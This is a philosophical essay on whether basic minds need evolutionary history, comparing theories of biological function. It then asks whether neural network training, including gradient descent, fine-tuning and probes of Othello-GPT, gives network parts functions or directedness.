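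| Normativity: its own needs determine what is good or bad for it | Sugar sustains it, and poison damages it | Gets its goals from outside, and isn't at risk if it fails |
| Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of what it does | Swims towards the sugar | Responds to prompts, though added software lets it partly direct itself |

The last condition requires more than benefiting from an interaction. A hospital patient benefits when a nurse does everything for them, but the patient isn't acting.

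Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. They call a model's activity "purpose-structured" rather than purposeful, because texts that people wrote for their own purposes shape it, and they compare ChatGPT to a library that talks. But they also criticise writers who treat the models as mere statistical parrots.

Their case is weakest on the third condition. As they acknowledge, memory, planning and access to tools let a model prompt itself, and models now carry out long tasks in this way. They also say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. This conflicts with their description of reasoning models, which have learned to evaluate their own steps, and such models often correct themselves without being asked.

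Engineers choose the loss function, but this is a weak reason to say that a model's standard for mistakes comes from outside, because frogs don't choose their standards either. A frog needs food because it inherited a body that needs it. A better argument is that failing doesn't endanger a model in the way it endangers a frog. A frog that never catches anything dies, whereas a model that answers badly all day keeps the same weights. The company that runs the model may withdraw it, but then the model ends because of the company's decision, not because of its own organisation. This difference is real, but whether it matters for a basic mind depends on whether a system has to be at risk in order to be directed at something, or only in order to be an autonomous agent.

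Tom Froese, himself an enactivist, thinks language models challenge the theory more seriously than this. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for the way a living being understands its surroundings in terms of what matters to it, and many of them thought that nothing could master language without it. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, Froese argues that they must now accept either that language models make sense of things without a living body or that mastering language doesn't require sense-making. He recommends accepting that the models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker. In his view, the claim that AI systems are mindless was persuasive largely because they lacked common sense, a problem that language models have overcome in practice. He adds that if competence can exist entirely without sense-making, it becomes harder to maintain that human thinking is bound up with lived experience.

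Froese had earlier taken the other side. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs argued in 2023 that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, which models can capture statistically. This suggests a way to accept that a model can master language without sense-making. People who make sense of the world leave traces of it in their writing, and a model learns from those traces. The model's mastery doesn't show that people could have written those texts without lived experience, just as a recording of a violin doesn't show that violinists can play without hearing. The comparison is imperfect because a model also answers new questions. But enactivists would probably have to give up less than Froese suggests to accept this option. They would have to stop treating fluent language as evidence of sense-making.

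Froese's own option also raises a problem for an enactivist who takes it. A language model doesn't need to catch anything to keep existing. If things can matter to it anyway, then self-maintenance is at most one source of the standard by which a system succeeds or fails, and the enactivist needs to find another source that applies to the model itself and not just to its users.

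## 2011 to 2024: which functions the basic minds of radical enactivism need

Radical enactivists follow teleosemantics in looking for the standard of success in a creature's history rather than in its need to keep itself alive. Whether they could do without that history depends on what kind of success and failure the simplest minds involve.

### Functions without content

Hutto (2011), in *Philosophy of mind's new lease on life*, presented the idea as a reasonable change to the ambitions of teleosemantics, one that would let its supporters talk to enactivists such as Thompson. Hutto and Myin call the result "teleosemiotics", which keeps the claim that selection fixes what a creature responds to but drops the claim that this gives the creature's states content.

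Hutto and Myin (2013), in *Radicalizing enactivism*, argue that only minds shaped by culture have content. The number of rings in a tree varies with the tree's age, but the rings have no content that could be true or false. They think the same is true of a brain state that varies with the presence of flies. Covariance is also symmetric, so it can't explain why a frog is directed at flies but flies aren't directed at states of the frog's brain. A history of selection can, because frogs evolved to catch flies but flies didn't evolve to get caught.

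Hutto and Myin give two reasons why such a history doesn't also yield content. They think we can fully explain what the frog does without saying that it represents anything. They also think truth involves a special kind of standard, which people accept when they make claims in a shared language. A frog that eats enough does well by the standard of selection, whatever it takes its food to be.

Dropping content also avoids a puzzle that Cummins and his colleagues raised in 2006. If selection favoured a state for having a certain content, the state must already have had that content. But on the teleosemantic theory, the state gets its content from selection. If we drop content, we need only suppose that the ancestors' responses were useful.

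In *The natural origins of content*, Hutto and Satne (2015) put contentless directedness to another use when they try to explain how thoughts with content arose from social practices such as language. The explanation would be circular if taking part in those practices already required such thoughts. They avoid this by supposing that our ancestors were directed at things before any of their states could be true or false.

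### Does history make the mind or only explain it?

These philosophers sometimes treat history only as a cause. Hutto and Myin appeal to selection to explain how contentless cognition "could have arisen naturally". In *REC*, Hutto (2015) writes that a creature's evolution and development have "shaped" its present tendencies. A duplicate of the creature could have the same tendencies without that history.

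Other passages go further. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* (Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno, 2024) quotes a passage from *Evolving Enactivism* in which Hutto and Myin refer to a "history of attunements that fix the norms". Elsewhere in the book, Hutto and Myin claim that covariance and "the norms of biological functionality" are all we need to understand basic minds. If history fixes the norms, and a creature is directed at something only if it can succeed or fail by those norms, then its history has constitutive relevance. This is probably the better reading, since teleosemiotics includes no other standard of success or failure.

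In the posts introducing the book, Hutto and Myin don't mention duplicates or artefacts. They model basic cognition on living systems, and their examples are bacteria, plants, animals and people. But if history is constitutive of directedness, they have to say that a swamp frog isn't directed at anything when lightning assembles it. They can add that it soon will be, because they allow individual learning to establish "new transient norms for perceiving and acting". A machine with the right kind of history might be directed at things too, unless they also require it to be alive.

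### From success to selection

Hutto and Myin don't set out a step-by-step argument that basic minds need a history, but their claims suggest one:

1. A basic mind is directed at things in its surroundings.
2. Whatever is directed at something can succeed or fail.
3. Success and failure require a standard that doesn't simply follow whatever the creature does.
4. Causal roles supply no such standard.
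5. A history of selection supplies one.
6. So a basic mind needs selected-effects functions.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else could supply the standard. Whether anything else could depends on what kind of standard a basic mind needs.

That a directed creature can fail is hard to deny, but there are several ways of falling short:

| Standard | What falls short | Example |
|---|---|---|
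| Outcome | An action that doesn't achieve its result | A healthy frog swallows a speck |
| Working order | A part that can't do what it is for | A frog's ruined eyes don't respond to anything |
| Accuracy | A state that says something false | Someone believes that a raisin is a fly |

Misrepresentation requires a standard of accuracy, but a basic mind has no states that could be inaccurate, so it seems to need only a standard for outcomes. A healthy frog that swallows a speck instead of a fly gets a bad outcome, even though its eyes and tongue may be working perfectly.

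This weakens the usual objection to Cummins's account, that it doesn't let a part have a function it can't perform. A frog that swallows a speck can still catch flies. A frog with ruined eyes no longer aims at flies, even if its eyes are still *for* seeing them. So a function that survives the loss of an ability is not enough for directedness, and it may not be necessary either.

A harder case is a frog with an injury that makes its tongue land a centimetre to the left of every fly. It seems to be aiming at flies, although it can't catch any. A selected-effects theorist can say that its snapping mechanism still has the function of catching food. But the frog is hungry now and would benefit from food, so the case doesn't require an appeal to evolutionary history.

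The real difficulty with Cummins's theory is that it doesn't tell us which outcome matters. We can analyse the frog's capacity to feed itself or its capacity to remove small objects from the air. A frog that swallows a speck fails at the first and succeeds at the second, and somebody has to choose which capacity counts. Causal roles alone therefore supply no standard, but the reason has little to do with malfunction.

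### Which things are targets?

Selection may not determine a single correct description of what the frog's snap targets either. Goode and Griffiths argued in 1995 that evolution shaped the snap to catch flies, small dark moving things and food, and that these descriptions are complementary. Hutto and Myin think this is a problem only for theories of content, because a creature can have a target without specifying it in any particular way.

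A frog may swallow a speck that is small, dark and moving but isn't food. To know whether the frog has failed, we have to know which things are its targets, even if it doesn't describe them to itself. Hutto and Myin therefore need the distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. Ancestral frogs left more offspring because they swallowed food, not because they swallowed small dark things as such, so selection can make getting food the successful outcome.

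Mark Rowlands raised another version of the problem in 2015, as Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno explain. He argued that whatever relates the frog's mechanism to flies relates it equally to their attached parts and to brief stages in a fly's existence. He concluded that we can't say what the frog is directed at without saying how the thing appears to the frog. This might matter for a theory of content, but the choice between these descriptions doesn't affect the standard for outcomes. A tongue that catches a fly also catches its attached parts, and no snap would succeed under one of these descriptions and fail under another.

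Basing the target on history also raises a causal problem. Hutto quotes Millikan's remark that a thing's having a function of this kind is a "causally impotent fact about it". He uses this against philosophers who want teleosemantic content to explain how brains produce behaviour, but it applies equally to contentless targets. If past selection makes food the frog's target, having that target does nothing to move the frog's tongue. Hutto and Myin can reply that selection explains why frogs have this response, not how it works. But then someone could understand everything about how a frog hunts without knowing whether its response was directed at anything. This is uncomfortably close to Richmond's complaint about representation.

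### A standard in the present

Hutto argues against the most obvious history-free standard, survival. He accepts that living things tend to keep themselves going, but thinks this sets a norm too weak to explain why a creature targets particular things. By that norm, anything that doesn't destroy the creature is acceptable, so a frog that swallows one speck and survives hasn't failed.

This argument works against a standard that only distinguishes life from death. But a frog that gets only specks grows weaker well before it dies. Other enactivists add that creatures regulate their behaviour according to whether conditions are getting better or worse for them. Hutto credits them with explaining goal-directed behaviour without content, and objects mainly to their calling it "sense-making". His argument shows that the standard must allow for degrees, but doesn't establish that it must come from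 the past. Thompson would go further, because he thinks selection can't explain the norms of living things. He traces those norms to the way living things generate and sustain themselves, and allows that a robot might someday do the same.

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, base contentless directedness on skill. A girl who has learned to ride a bicycle senses when she is losing her balance and corrects it without thinking. She has a better or worse "grip" on the situation, but her movements aren't true or false. Practice gave her this skill, but a duplicate of her who had never practiced would wobble and recover in the same way.

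This standard suits some creatures better than others. Kiverstein and Rietveld also discuss a tick, which drops from a branch when it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, runs about in the fur until it finds warmth, and then burrows. A tick that landed on a warm, furry cushion sprayed with the acid would presumably try to burrow, with no sign of sensing that anything was wrong. If this is a failure, it is because the tick needs blood. Kiverstein and Rietveld can say so because they count an animal's needs as part of its way of life, but then the tick's need sets the standard, rather than its sense of having a poor grip.

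Birdsong is a clearer case of self-correction. In a comment on Hutto and Myin's post, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson described how a young songbird hears an adult's song and may then stay silent for months. It sings badly at first, but it listens to itself and gradually matches the adult. If it is deaf, it never learns the song. Thomson thinks the bird must have stored a representation of the song. Myin replies that hearing the song changed the bird's brain, and that the changed brain can guide its practice without representing anything. He calls this "specificity without specification".

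If Myin is right, the bird has something like a contentless standard in the present state of its brain. A duplicate of the bird made during the silent months would work towards the same song. But we still need to know why matching the song is a success and not just the point where the process stops.

### Rust, flames and pendulums

Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, use comparisons with lifeless things to argue against directedness in general. They argue that responding to some things and not others is not enough for directedness, since water mixes with wine and not with oil, yet nobody thinks water is directed at wine. An enactivist might add that a creature stays what it is while it responds, but so does an iron bowl, which reacts with damp air and is still a bowl when it is rusty. If the creature must also actively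 keep itself going, flames and stars seem to qualify. They challenge enactivists to accept that candle flames are directed at things or give a principled reason to exclude them.

Hutto and Satne can reply that neither rusting nor burning was selected for. Rusting didn't spread among bowls by helping earlier bowls to reproduce, and what burning did for earlier flames doesn't explain why flames burn as they do now. The objection therefore threatens history-free accounts more. An organisational theorist can exclude flames because they don't have different parts that do different jobs, but a theorist who requires only self-maintenance can't exclude them.

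Abramova and Villalobos next argue that observers ascribe goals to creatures that don't have them. When we pull a pendulum aside and let go, it returns to the centre. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby remarked that a medieval scientist would have said it "seeks the centre". A thermostat uses feedback to return a room to a set temperature. Ashby's Homeostat, an electromagnetic device, also has a second level of feedback, which changes its responses when a variable leaves its proper range. An animal in pain similarly changes its behaviour until the pain stops.

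Animals have many such mechanisms, which affect one another, and unlike the Homeostat, animals disintegrate without a supply of energy. Abramova and Villalobos think these differences set animals apart, and that an animal's purposes are only how such complicated stability looks from outside. They compare this to the way the sun appears to go round the earth.

The comparison with the sun's apparent motion is misleading. Astronomy contradicts the claim that the sun goes round the earth, but an account of a frog's feedback mechanisms doesn't contradict the claim that the frog is after food, just as explaining heat by the motion of molecules doesn't show that nothing is hot. Abramova and Villalobos still need to argue that having a goal takes more than feedback. Their examples do raise a problem for anyone who thinks feedback is enough, who may have to accept that the Homeostat has directedness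 too.

They also question whether a frog is directed at its surroundings rather than the reverse. Its senses affect its muscles through its nerves, and its muscles affect its senses through the environment, because each movement changes what it sees. An observer in the tiny gap between two nerve cells might call that gap the world and treat the rest of the loop as directed at it. But the loop isn't the only evidence. A selectionist has a reason to treat the frog as the thing with goals, because frogs reproduce and the gaps between their nerve cells don't. An organisational theorist has one too, because the frog's body maintains itself, whereas the pond doesn't maintain itself by means of the frog.

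Whether catching food helped ancestral frogs reproduce doesn't depend on observers either. Abramova and Villalobos could still say that an observer has to turn this fact into a standard. But the standard need only be the difference between outcomes that helped the trait spread and outcomes that didn't.

### Learning to catch a ball

Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno accept contentless directedness, but argue that evolution can't fully explain how an individual comes to have it. A child with a normal brain won't learn to speak without other people around, so inheriting the right mechanisms isn't enough. Hutto and Myin make room for learning but, according to Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno, have no detailed account of it.

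They take one from ecological psychology, the approach to perception that James and Eleanor Gibson founded. It holds that an animal finds the information it needs by exploring its surroundings and doesn't have to build an inner picture of them. Learning is an "education of attention", in which a novice gradually moves from poor clues to better ones.

For example, a novice trying to catch a ball might go by its shadow or sound. An expert uses a quantity that psychologists call tau:

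tau = the ball's apparent size ÷ the rate at which its apparent size grows

Suppose a ball 0.2 metres wide is 10 metres away and approaching at 5 metres per second. It takes up an angle of about 0.02 radians in the catcher's view, and this angle is growing by about 0.01 radians per second. Dividing one by the other gives 2 seconds, which is how long the ball will take to arrive. For width *w*, distance *d* and speed *v*, the calculation is approximately

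(*w*/*d*) ÷ (*wv*/*d*²) = *d*/*v*.

The width cancels out, and the catcher doesn't need to know the distance or the speed separately. Experiments on intercepting balls and balancing poles support the idea that people improve by shifting to more informative variables of this kind.

Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno conclude that this process establishes the target, but they also describe learners as starting with a goal to satisfy. A novice who drops the ball has already failed to catch it, so catching it must have been the goal before the novice learned to use tau. Their theory of ecological learning explains how a creature gets better at reaching its target, but not what makes something its target. Evolution or the creature's present needs could do that.

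The theory also doesn't show that the learning is constitutively relevant. If an expert is skilled because they use tau, the expert's duplicate would be just as skilled at the first throw. Hutto and Myin's suggestion that learning selects behaviour by its consequences would give history a bigger role, but then something has to determine which consequences count as good.

### What each account can support

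No account of function explains a basic mind by functions alone. A heart has a function on every account, but it isn't directed at anything in the animal's surroundings. Hutto has long held that directedness belongs to the whole organism and shows in how it behaves. If we assume a creature that responds to its surroundings as a frog does, the accounts compare like this:

| Account | Why swallowing a speck is a failure | Is a swamp frog's first snap directed? | Main cost |
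|---|---|---|---|
| Selected-effects | Snapping evolved because it got food | No | The target plays no part in producing the snap |
| Selection plus learning (Hutto and Myin) | Evolution or the frog's own learning set a norm | No, but later snaps can be | Something must decide which consequences count as good |
| Causal-role | The speck contributes nothing to feeding | Yes, if feeding is what we want to explain | The target depends on what we choose to explain |
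| Propensity | Food improves the frog's chances of survival | Yes, relative to a habitat | The habitat comes from history or from our choice |
| Organisational | Food helps to maintain the frog | Yes, once its body is maintaining itself | Only self-maintaining systems can have basic minds |

The argument from success to selection therefore doesn't show that a basic mind must have a history of selection. The argument would be stronger if basic minds could misrepresent things, but radical enactivists deny that they can. A hungry frog already has something to gain or lose, and that seems enough to make swallowing a speck a failure.

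Among the history-free accounts, the organisational one supports basic minds best, because it doesn't leave the target to an observer's choice. A radical enactivist who adopted it could accept that the swamp frog has a basic mind almost as soon as it forms. But a machine that doesn't maintain itself could not have a basic mind on those grounds, whatever its history. Hutto and Myin's own theory could allow such a machine a basic mind if some process in its past did for it what evolution or learning does for a frog.

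## 2021 to 2026: whether training gives a network's parts functions

A language model did not evolve by natural selection, but its weights have their present values partly because of how they affected its output during training. Since 2021 several philosophers have argued that training, or the purpose behind it, gives parts of a network functions. Most of them use functions to explain content, so applying their conclusions to basic minds takes a further step.

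### From a chatbot's job to its parts

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin infers the functions of a system's parts from the function of the whole. His example is a medical chatbot that talks to patients, works out what is probably wrong and recommends what to do. If a patient has a rash, the chatbot can hardly do this without keeping track of the rash, so some part of it probably has the function of carrying information about the rash, even though the chatbot receives only text.

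Butlin reached a different verdict on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its function was to continue texts, so he thought its parts represented words rather than skin or rashes. GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in one trivia test correctly, but Butlin explained this by saying that true sentences are often common. A network can name the king who came before John just by tracking which words tend to follow which. He expected such a network to repeat common misconceptions too. People could use GPT-3 to answer questions, but that use had not shaped it, and Butlin thinks only a purpose that shaped a device can determine what its states represent.

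For Butlin, the purpose that shaped a device is a performance that its maker intended. This definition works for explaining what a chatbot's states are about, but Garson's warning about circularity applies if it is used to explain what it is to have a mind. Butlin's contrast between chatbots and language models has changed, because today's chatbots are language models with further training. The contrast is now between two stages in the history of one network.

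Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, base function on training rather than on anyone's intentions. They take the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in minimising the loss. Configurations that reduce error tend to persist, much as traits that increase fitness do.

If a part's function is just to lower the loss, every useful part of a network has the same very general function. All of an animal's adaptations helped its ancestors to reproduce, but we say the heart is for pumping because pumping is how it helped. To say what a part of a network is for, we likewise need to know how it lowered the loss.

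### Fine-tuning, pre-training and a board game

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give a more specific answer. They ask how the lists of numbers inside a language model could be about anything beyond language, and they set two conditions:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain.
2. Selection or learning favoured the state because it carries that information.

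The journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps both conditions. The first is fairly easy to meet. People who had seen fires wrote about them, so their texts carry information about fires, and a network that learns from the texts can acquire that information. We learn about quarks and ancient cities through similar chains of information.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. Suppose judges read pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one, and training then makes the preferred answers more probable. Internal states that help produce true answers will be strengthened because of the information they carry. Such a state can still fail, as when the model invents a fact.

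Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether a model has any states that are about the world, since pre-training accounts for most of what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have meaning are separate questions. This seems right. Dretske's blue jay acquires a state with a new function after just one bad meal, which leaves most of its abilities unchanged.

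Goldstein and Levinstein are more tentative about pre-training. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network trained to predict the next word can use fewer resources by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a view of the board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to identify what was on each of the 64 squares from the network's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When researchers altered the activity so that a piece seemed to have changed sides, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

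Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying information about the board, since that is how they helped with prediction. They expect states to gain such functions only in limited domains, because most text doesn't follow strict rules as Othello does. Even for Othello, the conclusion is open to doubt, because the moves so far completely determine the board. No training example could therefore distinguish a state that is for tracking the board from one that is for summarising the list of moves.

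Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, draws a more modest conclusion about a simpler system. Mallory starts with Word2Vec, a 2013 algorithm that gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the embedding for "queen". On Mallory's analysis, the embeddings describe the contexts in which these words appear, rather than monarchs themselves.

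Mallory also classifies embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for representations that both describe and direct, as a bee's dance does. An embedding indicates something about a word's use and guides the next stage of the calculation. Because Word2Vec involves no fine-tuning, this analysis is compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument. But it suggests that when training rewards only prediction, we should look for functions that concern text before looking for ones that concern the world.

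### One network or many

All these arguments for functions from training assume that it is enough like selection. The two procedures are easiest to compare in a network with only two weights, whose output is

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

Suppose that both inputs are always 1, the right answer is always 1, and both weights start at 0. The loss is half the square of the error, and the step size is 0.1. Gradient descent then changes each weight by this rule:

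new weight = old weight + 0.1 × (1 − output) × input

| Step | Output before the step | Each weight after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.244 |
| *n* | 1 − 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ | 0.5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) |

Both weights approach 0.5, and the output approaches 1.

A programmer could also solve this problem by evolutionary search, which means making many copies of the network with random changes, testing them all and copying the best. Suppose the first round produces four networks:

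| *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.405 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.405 |
| −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.551 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The programmer keeps the last network and discards the others. This search has gone from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), just as gradient descent did, but it actually produced competing networks that did worse. Gradient descent calculated from the slope of the loss that slightly larger weights would do better, without producing any competing networks.

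Goldstein and Levinstein consider a different contrast between evolution and training. Mutations are random, while gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss. They think this doesn't matter, because both processes give the idea of a goal a clear meaning. They are right that randomness doesn't matter, since hearts could still have spread because they pumped even if useful mutations had been more common than harmful ones.

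The lack of rivals is a bigger problem. When gradient descent sets a weight to 0.1, that value has not yet done anything, so its effects can't explain why it is there. The first step is more like fitting wipers to a new car because they will clear the windscreen. Later steps do depend on what the weights have done. With a step size of 0.6, for example, both weights would rise to 0.6 and the output would be 1.2, which is too high. The next step would lower them to 0.48. Training therefore corrects values that turn out badly, though it doesn't compare them with rivals.

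Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection can do without a population. He borrows a model from Richard Dawkins and Neander, which works like a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. Someone who tried one random combination a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit on a particular phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the job takes about ten minutes, and there is still only one lock. In Arthur's view, cumulative selection requires that

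- a system's features vary randomly;
- some states last longer than others; and
- how long a state lasts is similar to how long recent states lasted.

Arthur includes neural networks among his examples. The two-weight network fits the last two conditions quite well. Its weights change by 0.1, then 0.08, then 0.064, so it stays longer near the states that work better, and each state builds on the one before. But nothing in it varies at random. In real training the examples come in random order, so a single step may make the network worse at the task as a whole. Most harmful changes still never happen, whereas the lock keeps showing wrong letters until a right one appears.

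Persistence isn't enough for a function either, since the units stuck at zero persist without having one. Arthur's conditions explain how a single system can become well adapted, but they don't determine which of its lasting features have functions.

### When two inputs always agree

Suppose the first input in the two-weight network comes from a food detector and the second from a detector for small dark things. After training, a speck sets off only the second detector. The network outputs 0.5, and it is unclear whether the output should have been 1 or 0.

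The training history doesn't decide the matter, because the two weights went through the same values for the same reasons. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which applies ideas from teleosemantics to AI, recalls a similar complaint by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If all flies, and only flies, were small dark flying things, selection would seem to favour catching flies and catching small dark flying things equally. In the frog's case, Neander can reply that food nourished its ancestors and darkness didn't. Nothing comparable distinguishes the network's inputs, since each contributed half of every output and swapping them would have made no difference.

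Varying the inputs doesn't help if they still always agree. Suppose both are 1 when the right answer is 1 and 0 when it is 0. When both inputs are 0, the output is also 0, so there is no error and the weights don't change. On the other examples, the weights go through the same values as before.

Evolutionary search doesn't solve the problem either, because the uncertainty comes from the examples rather than from the lack of a population. The weights (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all give perfect answers while the inputs agree, so which network survives depends on chance.

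Training can also include cases in which only the food input predicts the right answer, which is 1 for food without a small dark thing and 0 for a small dark thing without food. Starting from 0.5 each, the weights move to 0.55 and 0.45 after one example of each kind and to about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten of each, and they continue towards 1 and 0. The history now gives us a reason to say that the network is for responding to food, since the weights moved apart because only the food input predicted the answer. Any output that the network still produces for a small dark thing without food is then an error.

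However, a network can reach the same weights in a different way. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 and −0.5, and both inputs are always 1. Each weight rises by the same amount at every step, so they approach 1 and 0. This network also ends up ignoring small dark things, but only because of its starting weights. The inputs never differed during training, so training never favoured ignoring one of them.

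Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a large-scale case of this sort, which they call Lucky Pre-Training. One model goes through pre-training and fine-tuning. Another goes through only pre-training but, by coincidence, ends up with the same weights. They conclude that the second model has whatever functions pre-training can establish but lacks those that the first got from fine-tuning. They also imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one, and they say its states have no functions until it learns something. These verdicts follow from their second condition. Someone who doubts that history matters could object that models with the same weights would give the same answers to every question.

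### Neander, Garson and Shea

Neander's definition concerns organisms, ancestors and genes, so no network meets it. A looser version would require that a selection process favoured earlier items of the same type over rivals because of something they did. Evolutionary search meets this requirement. In gradient descent, each value of a weight depends on the previous one, much as Millikan's copies depend on their originals. But a weight has only one value at a time, so its values never compete with each other.

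Developers often train several versions of a network and release the best one, so the released network is selected over rivals. But choosing a whole network also keeps the weights that made no difference to its success, just as Sober's toy, which sorts balls by size, lets green balls through because the small ones are green. This selection alone would not show what any particular weight was for.

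Millikan uses rivals in her theory of functions to exclude cycles such as rain and clouds, and to give a definite answer to what a trait is better than. Gradient descent also makes a definite comparison, between a weight's current value and very slightly larger or smaller values. The slope of the loss gives the result of this comparison, which causes the weight to change. The rain cycle involves no such comparison. Someone who wants rivals for Millikan's reasons could therefore accept the comparison in gradient descent as a substitute, though the resulting function would no longer be a selected-effects function in Neander's sense.

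Garson requires differential retention in a population whose members affect one another's prospects by using a common resource. In the two-weight network, the best candidate for a common resource is the remaining error. If the second weight were fixed at 0, the first would grow to 1. When both can change, each reduces the error that drives the other's growth, and both stop at 0.5.

While the inputs agree, neither connection outlasts the other, so neither gets a function on Garson's theory. This stage is closer to what he calls construction. When the inputs differ, one connection strengthens as the other fades, much as one nerve cell stays connected to a muscle fibre while the others withdraw. The surviving connection could have the function of passing on the signal from the food detector.

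*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes the training of large networks in similar terms. Their random starting weights contain many different patterns, and gradient descent strengthens those that reduce the error and weakens the rest. This makes it more plausible that there is something to select from. But calling an error a resource is a stretch. Two heaters that share a thermostat also reduce each other's work by warming the room, and we wouldn't usually say they form a population.

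Shea's theory is the easiest to satisfy because it counts learning from feedback and doesn't require rivals. But it also requires the outcome to be robust, and the two-weight network fails this condition when both inputs are always 1. The network does a little better when the inputs differ, and a large language model meets the condition easily because it handles a huge variety of prompts.

| Theory | Evolutionary search | Gradient descent, inputs always 1 | Gradient descent, inputs differ |
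|---|---|---|---|
| Neander, without genes | Can give functions | No function, because there are no rivals | No function, because there are no rivals |
| Garson | Can give functions | No function, because neither connection outlasts the other | The surviving connection has a function, if error counts as a resource |
| Shea | Can give functions if the outcome is robust | No function, because the outcome isn't robust | The right answer can be a task function, given enough variety |

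Gradient descent is therefore better described as learning than as natural selection. An etiological theory that lets learning create functions should let training create them too, provided the examples varied in the right ways. But Shea's theory raises the question of why the end point of the process counts as success, which Lalor also faced about the hand and the fly. For a network, engineers chose the loss and other people often supplied the feedback.

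### A borrowed link to the world

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, grants that gradient descent is a kind of selection and asks what it selects for. A frog whose detector responds to shadows goes hungry, so contact with the world corrects it. A language model, by contrast, does well in training if it produces suitable language. Human raters may care about the facts, but they score a text by comparing it with what they believe, and only the score reaches the model. Cojocariu concludes that the model's link to the world derives from the raters' own.

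Cojocariu adds that "causal ancestry is not causal coupling". When a fly leaves the frog's field of view, the frog's fly detector stops responding. Fires are among the remote causes of a language model's weights, but no fire controls what the model's states do now. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon comes to mean a deadly near-vacuum, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air.

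The Mars case is weaker than it looks. Frogs moved to a laboratory full of moving pellets would keep snapping at them, and historical theorists would call the snaps errors *because* the frogs' responses came from somewhere else. A function that comes from the past can easily be out of date. The settlers could also tell the model where it was, which would probably change its answers without changing its weights.

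The point about raters is more serious. If the two-weight network's first input is whether a statement is true and its second is whether raters believe it, the inputs agree as long as the raters are right, and the history of training doesn't determine which of them the model's states are for tracking. When the raters are wrong, the inputs differ, but the reward follows the raters' belief, so training strengthens the weight on that belief instead of the weight on truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this problem in their example by supposing that the judges always choose the more truthful answer, though real judges don't always do so.

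The first part of the best reply is that a standard can come from somebody else and still apply to the system it shaped. Farmers bred sheepdogs from the dogs they judged to be good at herding, but it is the dog that watches the sheep and fails when one gets away. Cojocariu says that in biology the organism whose states acquire content is always the one whose survival exerts the selection pressure, but domestic animals are at least a partial exception.

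Training also doesn't have to depend on a rater's beliefs. An automatic check can run a program the model has written and reward the model only if the program works. Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, the positions of the robot's joints and records of actions. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. If a robot is rewarded only when a cup is in its hand, the reward depends on where the cup is, not on what anyone believes about it.

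This answers Cojocariu's claim that training affects only language. It doesn't give the robot needs of its own, which an organisational theorist would require, but an etiological theory that counts learning requires only the right history for a part to have a function.

### What carries over to minds without content

Coelho Mollo and Millière state that having states with content doesn't entail having a mind. Radical enactivists hold that a basic mind doesn't need content. So neither the success nor the failure of these arguments would show whether a language model has a basic mind.

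Hutto and Myin's second condition, a history that fixes norms, carries over most easily, since they allow individual learning to fix some norms. If training can give a state the function of carrying information about a board, it can presumably also make responding to the board count as success without giving the state any content. A radical enactivist could describe Othello-GPT as Myin describes the songbird, by saying that training changed the network and that its changed condition now guides its moves without having any content about the squares.

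A theory that does without content still faces the problem of the two inputs. If the inputs always agreed in training, nothing in the training history makes a response to a speck a success or a failure, and the theory needs that distinction.

The informational condition carries over less well to language models. Directedness depends on how a whole creature responds to its surroundings, and a language model responds mostly to text. The safest conclusion from its training is that it is geared to respond to patterns in text, as Mallory's analysis of embeddings would lead us to expect. The case that it is directed at fires or rashes is weaker. They left traces in the text, but a model without sensors or tools can't approach them, avoid them or try again after missing them. A robot that learned to pick up cups is a better candidate for directedness at things around it, even if its internal states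 are much simpler.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that teleosemantics explains the content of states within a system already organised to use them, and was not meant to explain how such a system arises. In a language model, later layers use what earlier ones produce. This may be enough to give the earlier layers functions, but a function alone doesn't amount to directedness. A heart, for example, has a function without being directed at anything.

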